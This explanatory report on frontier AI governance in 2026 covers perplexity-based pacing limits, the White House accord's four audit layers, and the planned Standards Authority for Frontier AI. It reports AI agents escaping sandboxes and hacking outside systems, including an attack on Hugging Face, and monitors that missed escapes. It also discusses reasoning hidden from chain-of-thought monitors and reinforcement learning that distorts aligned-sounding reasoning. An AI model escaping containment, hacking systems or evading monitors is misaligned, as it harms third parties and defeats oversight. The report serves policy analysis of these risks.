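Suppose a model gave the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms are about −0.69, −1.39, −0.69 and −1.39, and their average is −1.04. The loss is therefore 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.83. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.83 equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

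The text has to be "held out", meaning the model did not see it in training. OpenAI used part of its own code. The table gives some of the losses OpenAI published, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other two columns are calculated from the loss, and the average probability is a geometric mean.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token |
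|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

Small differences in loss can evidently accompany very large differences in what a model can do, which makes it hard to choose a limit in advance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. If developers agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70, they would be guessing about what a model at 0.69 could do.

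### The acceleration in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's 13 published models, leaving out an unreleased one. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI would need less than five months to get from a loss of 0.76 to 0.70 at the recent rate, compared with almost three years at the earlier rate.

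The earlier rate is an average over a very uneven period. Mowshowitz points out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

Researchers disagree about why the loss then fell so quickly. One possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research, and Pachocki thinks there could be an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (gw, 2026), offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of human research at once and use computing power that had since become available. Brockman has described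 a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right but thinks Cotra and colleagues should have considered it. If it is right, the rate since February is a poor guide to the next few years, because the gains from that accumulated research and computing power would come only once.

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a third possibility, that the curve's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it used only a small amount of held-out text.

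### Comparing one company with another

A shared threshold requires scores that are comparable across companies, but perplexity depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose a second model divides the text in the earlier example into two long tokens and gives each a probability of 0.125. Both models give the whole text a probability of 1 in 64, so they are equally good at predicting it, but the second has a perplexity of 8 and the first 2.83. Even small differences in how models divide text matter on OpenAI's scale. If two companies' models predicted the same code equally well, but one divided it into 5 per cent fewer tokens, that model would have a loss of 0.80 when the other had 0.76. That difference is two-thirds of the distance from 0.76 to 0.70.

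Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens easily solves this problem, since both models in the example would then get the same score. The choice of text is a bigger problem. Raschka mentions that developers have to decide how much code to include in a model's training data. A company that included more code would probably do better on OpenAI's test without improving as much at law or medicine. A company could also do well by training on the test itself.

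Developers would therefore need a common hidden test that covered many kinds of text. OpenAI can hardly supply it, since it would have to give its own code to rivals. Somebody independent would have to collect new text, keep it secret and run every company's models on it before any later training. Companies do not usually give outsiders access to models at that stage, but embedded evaluators could run the test on the company's own computers. The evaluators would have to replace the text from time to time, because it could leak each time it is used.

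Until such a test exists, perplexity is more useful for following one company's progress than for comparing companies. Mowshowitz thinks scores need not be comparable across companies at first, provided that each company publishes a series for its own models. Publishing first put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because its competitors now have a clearer picture of where it stands. Anthropic responded within two weeks, publishing its own loss curve "in kind" on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This is how cooperation works in a stag hunt, although a company gives up far less by sharing a graph than by delaying a model.

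### Abilities that the loss does not capture

The loss measures only what a model has gained from pretraining, not what reinforcement learning adds afterwards or what the finished model can do with tools and hours to spend on a task. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same loss, GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

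A limit on loss would have missed one of the most important recent changes in AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time that reasoning models appeared, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. OpenAI's loss hardly changed during those years, so anyone tracking only loss would have concluded that the company was making no progress.

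In 2026, by contrast, the loss began to fall much faster, but two indices of general capability did not show a similar break. On 5 December, METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ in how much they gain from being able to write many tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises their explanation. A model may become much better at predicting the next token without improving as much when it can reason at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Whatever the explanation, a regulator relying on the loss would have been too relaxed in 2024 and might be too alarmed now.

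Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. For example, Pachocki's September essay says that a model pushed hard enough towards difficult goals can learn to distort aligned-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves them. A company that relied on reinforcement learning to stay within a limit on loss might therefore end up with a model that was just as capable but less trustworthy.

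Kaplan also worries that companies would spend the waiting time inventing better training methods. If gw is right about 2026, two years of accumulated research at OpenAI produced a sudden jump when the obstacle disappeared, and the same could happen when a limit is raised. The limit would then delay new abilities without making them arrive more gradually. The delay could still be worthwhile if safety researchers used it well, but people would have less time to adjust after each limit rose.

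These objections are weaker against using perplexity for OpenAI's first threshold than against using it to measure everything a model can do. Pachocki observes that a chain of thought does not reduce a model's perplexity, so perplexity reflects what the model can do without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads the chain of thought cannot detect this ability. When perplexity falls, developers therefore have some reason to expect that monitoring will become harder, as it did when Astra began to solve long mathematics problems without written working. A developer would still have to test its monitors directly, because perplexity does not measure how much harder monitoring will become.

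Perplexity also has practical advantages over the alternatives. A limit on computing power becomes less effective as companies learn to do more with the same chips, whereas perplexity reflects those efficiency gains. Developers can measure it during training, and Kaplan notes that they can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore see a limit approaching and stop before it finished a model it was not supposed to use. Many tests of hacking or biological knowledge give results only once the model is finished.

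### A limit without a number

Altman and Brockman give no timetable and do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

This is a fair description of the current text, but a limit that can rise can still be meaningful. Governments change speed limits and permitted doses of medicines when they have better evidence. It matters a great deal who decides that the evidence is good enough, and so far OpenAI has decided this for itself. At the beginning of August, the company said it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in Astra and slowed the model down, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026). Customers were using Astra by 11 September.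 OpenAI may well have had adequate safeguards by then, but it had written the threshold and also judged whether it had met the conditions for going ahead.

OpenAI has previously compared shared standards for AI with building codes and fire standards. A building code specifies details such as the width of a staircase, and an inspector can refuse to approve a building that doesn't comply. An equally specific rule for AI might forbid a company from using a model with a loss below 0.70 on a shared hidden test, even internally, until its monitors caught 99 per cent of deliberate escape attempts. Both numbers are invented, and developers would also have to negotiate the test conditions. AISI's monitor missed many of Claude Mythos 5.2's escapes from the least protected sandbox but almost none of its most complicated escapes, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which sandbox the rule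 specified.

Supporters see the proposal as a start. Cotra, who helped analyse the acceleration for METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit in many possible schemes for pacing AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for publishing more than Anthropic had at that point. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several, and criticised Anthropic for preferring tests of capability without naming a specific one. Lorica would pay at least as much attention to two other questions: how much of the work of building new models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it. Neither has an agreed unit of measurement yet. AI's share of the work is close to what Amodei's waiting period is meant to control, and progress in monitoring is OpenAI's own first threshold.

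Kaplan says each company could adopt the idea individually by promising not to cross a common limit until it could monitor its models well enough. If companies agreed on the limit together, they might face an antitrust challenge like Buist v. Anthropic. Individual promises avoid some of that risk but are easier to abandon, as Anthropic's former pledge to pause showed.

In September Pachocki suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce shared safety rules. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that pacing would require developers to act collectively and governments to change developers' incentives and help with monitoring. It promised concrete proposals soon. The November statement offers a possible measure but still does not specify what governments would do. In the week of OpenAI's second pause, reporters asked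 President Trump about slowing AI, and he replied that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

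## The White House accord signed by six companies

On 29 September, four days after OpenAI announced its pause, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on how companies should supervise their own frontier models. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is one page long, with a second page for signatures. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not AI far beyond human ability. Trump prefers the term, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

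Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though both had joined the voluntary commitments of 2023 and Microsoft had published its draft code of conduct two weeks before the accord. No Chinese developer signed.

### One failure, four layers

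The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. In the second, an internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems. In the third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working. In the fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other three layers and makes sure that the company acts on them.

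Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents of this kind, and Anthropic alone had reported four. Most of the incidents began in tests, which the phrase "training and deployment" does not clearly cover, so the separate rule on hacking fills an important gap. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must apply to risky internal uses of advanced models as well as to public releases. As written, the accord largely covers both.

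A hypothetical failure shows what each layer adds. A developer monitors the network traffic of all its AI agents. An engineer then moves some tests to a new group of servers and forgets to install the monitor there, leaving 8 per cent of runs unmonitored. For three weeks, agents on those servers contact outside websites.

The staff who run the monitor are unlikely to notice, because a server without a monitor raises no alarms, just like a server whose agents are all behaving well. The internal team can find the gap by staging harmless fake escapes in randomly chosen runs and counting how many trigger an alarm. The chance that none of the fake escapes falls on an unmonitored server is 19 per cent if the team stages 20, and below 2 per cent if it stages 50. Once the team finds the gap, the engineers install the monitor.

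The outside auditor confirms that the monitor now works everywhere, but discovers that nobody has looked at what the agents did during the three weeks. The internal team had considered the matter closed. The auditor tells the board committee, which has the servers shut down until the company completes a review.

The layers protect the company much better if they use separate sources of information. If each of the first three missed one failure in five, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three together would miss one in 125. But the internal team and the auditor may both choose their samples from the engineers' list of servers. If the new servers are not on it, all three layers will miss the gap. The auditor could compile a separate list from purchase records or electricity use, but would need far more access than someone who only reads the company's reports.

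The board committee matters most when executives already know about a problem and do not want to act. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an internal team with such a warning could take it to independent directors. Their independence may be limited in practice, however, because at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who oppose him.

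### Three lines in a bank

Banks and many other large companies organise their risk controls in a similar way, which auditors call the three lines model. The first line is the people who take the risks, such as traders and their managers. The second is the risk managers and compliance staff, who set limits and check whether the traders keep to them. The third is the internal auditors, who examine the first two lines and report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they criticise cannot suppress their findings. External auditors and government supervisors work from outside the company.

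The accord does not separate the second line from the third so clearly. Its internal team resembles a bank's internal auditors because it checks controls that other people run. But Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, describes the team's job as monitoring the safety of the company's models, which is closer to what a bank's risk managers do. If a company gave both jobs to the same people, they would be auditing their own monitoring. In the invented example, the staff who forgot the new servers would also choose where to stage the fake escapes.

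A complete set of lines can still fail. JPMorgan Chase had all three in 2012, when its London traders lost about $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the traders' unit had exceeded its risk limits more than 300 times in the first four months of that year. The bank's systems detected the breaches, but managers mostly ignored the warnings or raised the limits. Regulators then fined the bank about $920 million, which gave other banks a reason to take such warnings more seriously. The accord provides for detection but has no comparable penalty.

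### What the accord leaves out

Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments. No agency is responsible for checking them, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. In the first of the two payoff tables at the start, a rival's promise changes nothing without enforcement. The accord fits the second table better, because hiring an auditor costs a company much less than holding back a model. The commitments would be harder to keep if an auditor found a problem that would take months to fix while competitors went on releasing models.

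The signatories also did not define what makes a control adequate. An auditor has to assess whether the controls are working, but a monitor can work as its designers intended and still be too weak. AISI's monitor, for instance, caught some kinds of sandbox escape far more reliably than others. One auditor might pass that monitor and another fail it without either breaking the accord. Financial auditors apply detailed accounting rules, so two of them looking at the same books should reach roughly the same answer.

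The accord also doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings, which go to the board committee and can stay there. Neither Google nor the public would learn whether OpenAI had failed an audit. The companies' 2023 commitments were weak, but researchers could at least score the companies on what they had disclosed. Under the accord, outsiders may be able to confirm only that a company has hired an auditor. The White House has also been secretive about its own work in this area. In August it announced that it had completed a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models, but would not reveal what was in it or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

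Secrecy is a particular problem for an agreement that relies on conscience and reputation. *Trump, tech executives sign 'morally binding' AI document* (Singh, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution", and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A moral commitment can influence a company whose executives fear public disgrace, but breaking it harms the company's reputation only if the public, and not just the directors, finds out.

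Trump preferred self-policing on the grounds that frontier models are complex and it is "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that the difficulty is real, but the accord's third layer depends on outsiders getting into the models. Models too complex for a government inspector are also too complex for a private auditor, unless the auditor has better staff or better access. The companies can give auditors that access, and a law could require them to give it to the government as well.

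Trump said he was confident that the authorities would "nab" those responsible for misusing AI, and he mentioned the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. These agencies mainly deal with people who use AI to do harm, but nobody at OpenAI had told the AI agents to carry out the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Dates for December and January

The signatories promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Five days later, Trump created a task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The Force was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical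 infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (Associated Press, 2026).

The Force began work in mid-October and told AI companies to report incidents. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Reporting would help with one of the accord's gaps, since the government would learn of failures that a company might prefer to keep private.

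On 3 December the Force met the six companies to set deadlines, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). Reports of the meeting list SpaceX, which bought xAI earlier in the year, as the sixth company. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

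| Layer of the accord | Closest equivalent in a bank | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on models | Managers and risk managers | January 2027, for control standards |
| Internal team | Risk managers or internal auditors | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | External auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | The board's audit committee | January 2027, for board reviews |

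The companies will hire their auditors before they settle the standards for the controls those auditors are meant to assess. This order saves time, and experienced auditors could help improve the standards. But a contract signed in December may be too narrow for the standards agreed in January, and the auditor would then have to negotiate for more access with the company paying it.

### Does the deadline bind anyone?

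The companies agreed to this deadline and the accord's other dates at a meeting, and none of them has legal force. Faisal describes the deadline as one of the first firm dates in a voluntary pact that still has no penalties for missing them. If Meta had no auditor on 1 January, the Force could complain, but the accord gives it no power to fine Meta or stop it from training a model.

Other laws might apply in unusual circumstances. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has done so over broken public promises about privacy. Duball points out that Trump left the commission off his list of agencies. Investors in a listed company could also sue if the company told them it had an independent auditor when it did not. But both routes punish deception, so a company that openly admitted it was running late would face little legal risk from either.

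The government can also put informal pressure on companies that refuse to cooperate, because it buys AI services and controls exports. Writing about an earlier testing framework, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, pointed to the administration's use of export controls on Anthropic. It argued that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies for not complying. If the six companies fear such punishment, the December deadline may have more force than its legal status suggests.

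But this kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a penalty written into law. A company cannot know what will happen if it misses the deadline, and the punishment may depend more on its relations with the White House than on its safety record. An official could overlook a serious failure at a favoured company and punish a minor one at a company that had criticised the president. A published fine that applied equally to all six companies would give each more reason to believe its rivals would comply.

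The deadline is easy to meet. OpenAI has already presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as fulfilling the accord, despite their limited scope. A company could sign an even narrower agreement on 31 December and truthfully say that it had met the deadline.

### The case for a voluntary start

Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. The companies signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, while Congress was at an impasse over AI legislation. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Even a good law would probably have taken much longer, and the companies would have kept training more capable models in the meantime.

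The accord is also flexible, because its four layers do not depend on any particular technique. A company can replace a monitor that no longer works and keep the same internal team, auditor and committee. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in the technology had helped to make the recommendations of an earlier congressional task force on AI obsolete, though that group had reported less than two years before. A law that required developers to read their models' chains of thought could become outdated just as quickly if models came to do most of their reasoning without writing it down.

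According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Zuckerberg argued that several layers of auditing and controls would help people trust that the technology works as intended. But people have little reason to feel more confident because of audits whose results they never see. Huang saw no conflict between safety and innovation and said that developers were "moving together as one". If he is right, penalties are less necessary, because the companies already want the same thing. But several signatories had spent the month arguing about whether to slow down.

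The accord may also lead to a law, since its text leaves open whether the measures will later become laws or regulations. By then the companies would have working audit teams, and legislators could see which arrangements had found real problems. Londoño (2026), who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees a path towards a standard for self-regulation. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes the accord as a positive step in many ways but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

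The signatories and the White House disagree about how much should follow the accord. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, and Amodei has since asked for mandatory government testing. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it more as an achievement, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Trump still opposes federal legislation. A voluntary agreement can provide experience to draw on in a later law, but it can also give politicians a reason not to pass one, and so far the second effect looks at least as likely.

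### The case for liability

Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argues that companies cannot be left to supervise themselves. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm from AI is through "robust legal liability", regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. He thinks this race leads companies to make unsafe decisions that harm the public.

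Liability means that a company pays for the damage it causes. In a hypothetical case, a flaw would cost a developer $10 million to fix, and leaving it alone would carry a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does $2 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $20 million, so the fix is worth making for society as a whole, but a developer that pays for none of the damage saves $10 million by doing nothing. If it has to pay for all of the damage, the fix is cheaper. The accord would help the developer find the flaw but does not change this calculation.

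Liability also has weaknesses. If victims could recover only a quarter of their losses, the developer's expected bill would be $5 million, and doing nothing would again be cheaper. Victims may not be able to prove which company's model harmed them, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed everything a developer owns. Pascal therefore also asks for regulation, which can require a company to fix a flaw before it harms anyone.

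Courts may soon clarify how much liability already exists. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have brought a class action against OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face attack. They allege that the company broke a state law on computer fraud, and argue that it is responsible even if its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors before its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that it was unclear which laws would apply.

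Lawsuits could make the accord's audits more effective. If a company's directors ignored an auditor's report of a dangerous flaw, the victims of a later accident could use the report as evidence against the company. That risk would give directors a strong reason to act on bad news, but also a reason to hire an auditor who puts as little as possible in writing, which the accord does not prohibit.

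## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House accord asked six companies to hire outside auditors but did not settle who is qualified to audit an AI developer. Three of the six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already planning an organisation that could settle this. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September, reports that they want to create a self-regulatory body, through which an industry sets and checks rules for its own members. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

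OpenAI has publicly confirmed only part of this. On 15 September it said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, described several weeks of joint work on safety (Kitson, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, 2026). The name, timetable and duties come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The Next Web had not verified their account (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies do not appear to have announced a launch by early December and may have changed the plan since September.

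### How the public version stalled

The plan began as a proposal for something closer to a public regulator. On 14 July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* suggested that the United States set up a standards body under federal oversight, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before release in the United States.

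The proposal had unusually broad support. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among the proposal's backers and quotes Elon Musk calling it "a thoughtful framework overall". David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis roughly agreed on outside testing and on a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

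Within days, the White House was reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as supervisor. Officials circulated a draft executive order, but it stalled in August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

Mark Zuckerberg objected to the plan when Trump phoned him in the week of 17 August. He argued that anyone appointed to the body should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to scrap the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). In September Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang each called the White House, and the proposal quietly disappeared, according to Duprey's *Gang of 3* (2026). Musk had praised the idea two months earlier.

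Accounts differ on what stopped the order. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, while Stan reports that the order lacked support inside the administration. Both may be right, but the order was in trouble before the September calls. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further.

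The change was smaller than it sounds, because both designs that Washington was considering in early September were for a body run by industry, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). The companies lost the federal supervisor above that body, and with it any obvious way to make its tests compulsory. Zuckerberg helped to shape the White House accord, which *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces to his thinking at a state dinner the week before. Meta has signed that accord, which has no standards body behind it, and is not part of the standards body that its three rivals are planning.

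### Four kinds of work

SAFA would first support outside testing of models before release. Evaluators now use different tests and have different amounts of access to the models, so their results are hard to compare. Hassabis wants common tests of hacking ability, biological risks, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would help write these tests at first, but SAFA would eventually keep its own tests secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Outside tests of finished models would still have missed the attack on Hugging Face.

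The second job, setting rules for reporting incidents, might have done more. OpenAI's agents first gained unintended access to the internet on 26 May. If a rule had required developers to report any such event within three days, Google and Anthropic would have had six weeks to check their own sandboxes before the attack on 11 July. OpenAI might have benefited most, because the people who handled the July outage could have read their colleagues' report from May.

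Lehane compares this kind of cooperation with aviation, where competing companies have worked together on safety for decades. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. AI developers have no such protection, so SAFA would need to decide who can read their reports and how the information can be used.

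Third, SAFA would turn earlier voluntary promises into specific duties. In 2023, companies promised to protect their model weights, but each decided for itself what that meant. A specific rule might require two employees to approve any copying of the weights and an outside team to try to steal them once a year, and an auditor could check both. Drafting such rules would also reveal disagreements hidden by general promises, because a company that objects to a particular safeguard would have to say so.

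The fourth job is certifying auditors. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that SAFA would set qualifications both for people who audit models and for those who audit the companies. Certification will probably come too late for the first contracts under the accord, which the companies are supposed to sign by 31 December. It could still help with later contracts by excluding, for instance, firms that do a lot of other business with the developers they audit.

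But the companies under audit would then be choosing who may audit them, through a body they had founded. The choice of staff could create further conflicts. 李 reports that the working group discussed Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, as a possible science adviser. METR is one of the organisations that would presumably want certification, so Barnes would have to leave METR or stay out of those decisions. (The group's candidates for other leading posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Trump's former AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, though it had not approached everyone on its list.)

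Hassabis had also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger required it, but SAFA's reported duties do not include this. A coordinated slowdown would be the hardest part to defend against a charge of collusion, because three companies that slow down together restrict what their customers can buy.

### Who is covered, and who does the testing?

The working group has not settled which models count as frontier models. Hassabis would define them by their scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly as AI improves. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough.

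If the threshold rises along with the best models, a model that counts as frontier in 2026 might be exempt in 2028, even though it would be just as good at breaking into computers. It would be less dangerous only if defences had improved. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but would in time cover almost every developer, including small ones. SAFA could use both, with a fixed threshold for particular dangers such as hacking and a rising one for duties that only the leading companies need to meet.

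Whether SAFA would test models itself is also undecided. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the working group doubt that CAISI has enough resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more. Kahn reports that CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic.

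The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that tests of frontier models will produce findings that are themselves matters of national security. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. One sensible way to divide the work would therefore be for CAISI to handle tests that need classified knowledge, such as those on nuclear or biological weapons, and for SAFA to test whether agents escape from sandboxes or deceive their users. Developers would still need to know whose decision was final if one body approved a model and the other did not.

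Stan reports that SAFA's enforcement powers have not been set out. This is the most important gap in the plan, because nobody has said what would happen to a member that broke a rule. If SAFA expelled OpenAI, for example, OpenAI could still sell ChatGPT. Expulsion would hurt only if customers, insurers or the government cared about membership.

### The brokers' regulator and the nuclear institute

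FINRA is much harder for firms to ignore. It is a private non-profit organisation funded by members' fees, but the SEC oversees it, as Constellation Research explains in *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). By law, almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes the rules, and the SEC must approve most of them before they take effect. FINRA can fine or expel a firm that breaks a rule, and expulsion in practice closes the business. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts.

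Brokers could at first choose not to join FINRA's predecessor, which began work in 1939. It attracted members partly by letting them refuse outsiders the discounts they gave one another. A statute made this refusal legal. Congress closed the last way to stay out in 1983. No statute would protect Google, OpenAI and Anthropic if they agreed to withhold something valuable from developers that stayed out of SAFA.

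Legal power has not made FINRA strict. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who thinks its fines are so low that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. For example, if complying costs $5 million a year and a firm pays an $8 million fine every second year, breaking the rule saves it $1 million a year. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, although the consulting firm SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

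The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies more on pressure from other companies. American utilities founded it in 1979, within months of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its teams, which include experts from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO cannot fine a utility or close a plant, but chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. The industry's mutual insurer also requires membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

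These pressures work better when a government regulator backs them. INPO criticised the management of another Pennsylvania plant, Peach Bottom, for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the utility's board, and the company's two top executives soon left.

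Utilities also had strong reasons of their own to cooperate. Under federal law they share the cost of a major accident at any American plant, and each could now owe more than $150 million for every reactor it runs. A second accident as bad as Three Mile Island might have closed the whole industry. Most utilities were regional monopolies in 1979, so they lost no customers by telling one another what had gone wrong. Their situation was close to the stag hunt described earlier, in which a company gains most when everyone is careful. AI developers share some of this interest, since an incident at one company damages trust in the others. But they also compete for customers, who can leave OpenAI for Google after a bad report.

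| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, but the industry's insurer requires it | Undecided |
| Outside approval of its rules | SEC approves most rules | None, but plants must also meet the nuclear regulator's rules | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Poor grades and higher premiums | Not set out |
| Government regulator behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None |
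| What the public can see | Disciplinary decisions | Little, because plant grades are confidential | Not reported |

Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became far rarer in the two decades after INPO's founding, although stricter government rules and better equipment also helped. INPO is probably the more encouraging example for the three companies, because it achieved a lot without legal powers of its own. However, INPO was backed by a regulator that could close a plant and an insurer that could charge more after a bad grade, and SAFA would have neither. The insurer may be easier to replace. If SAFA published its audit results, banks and hospitals could refuse to buy from a developer that failed, and insurers could charge it more.

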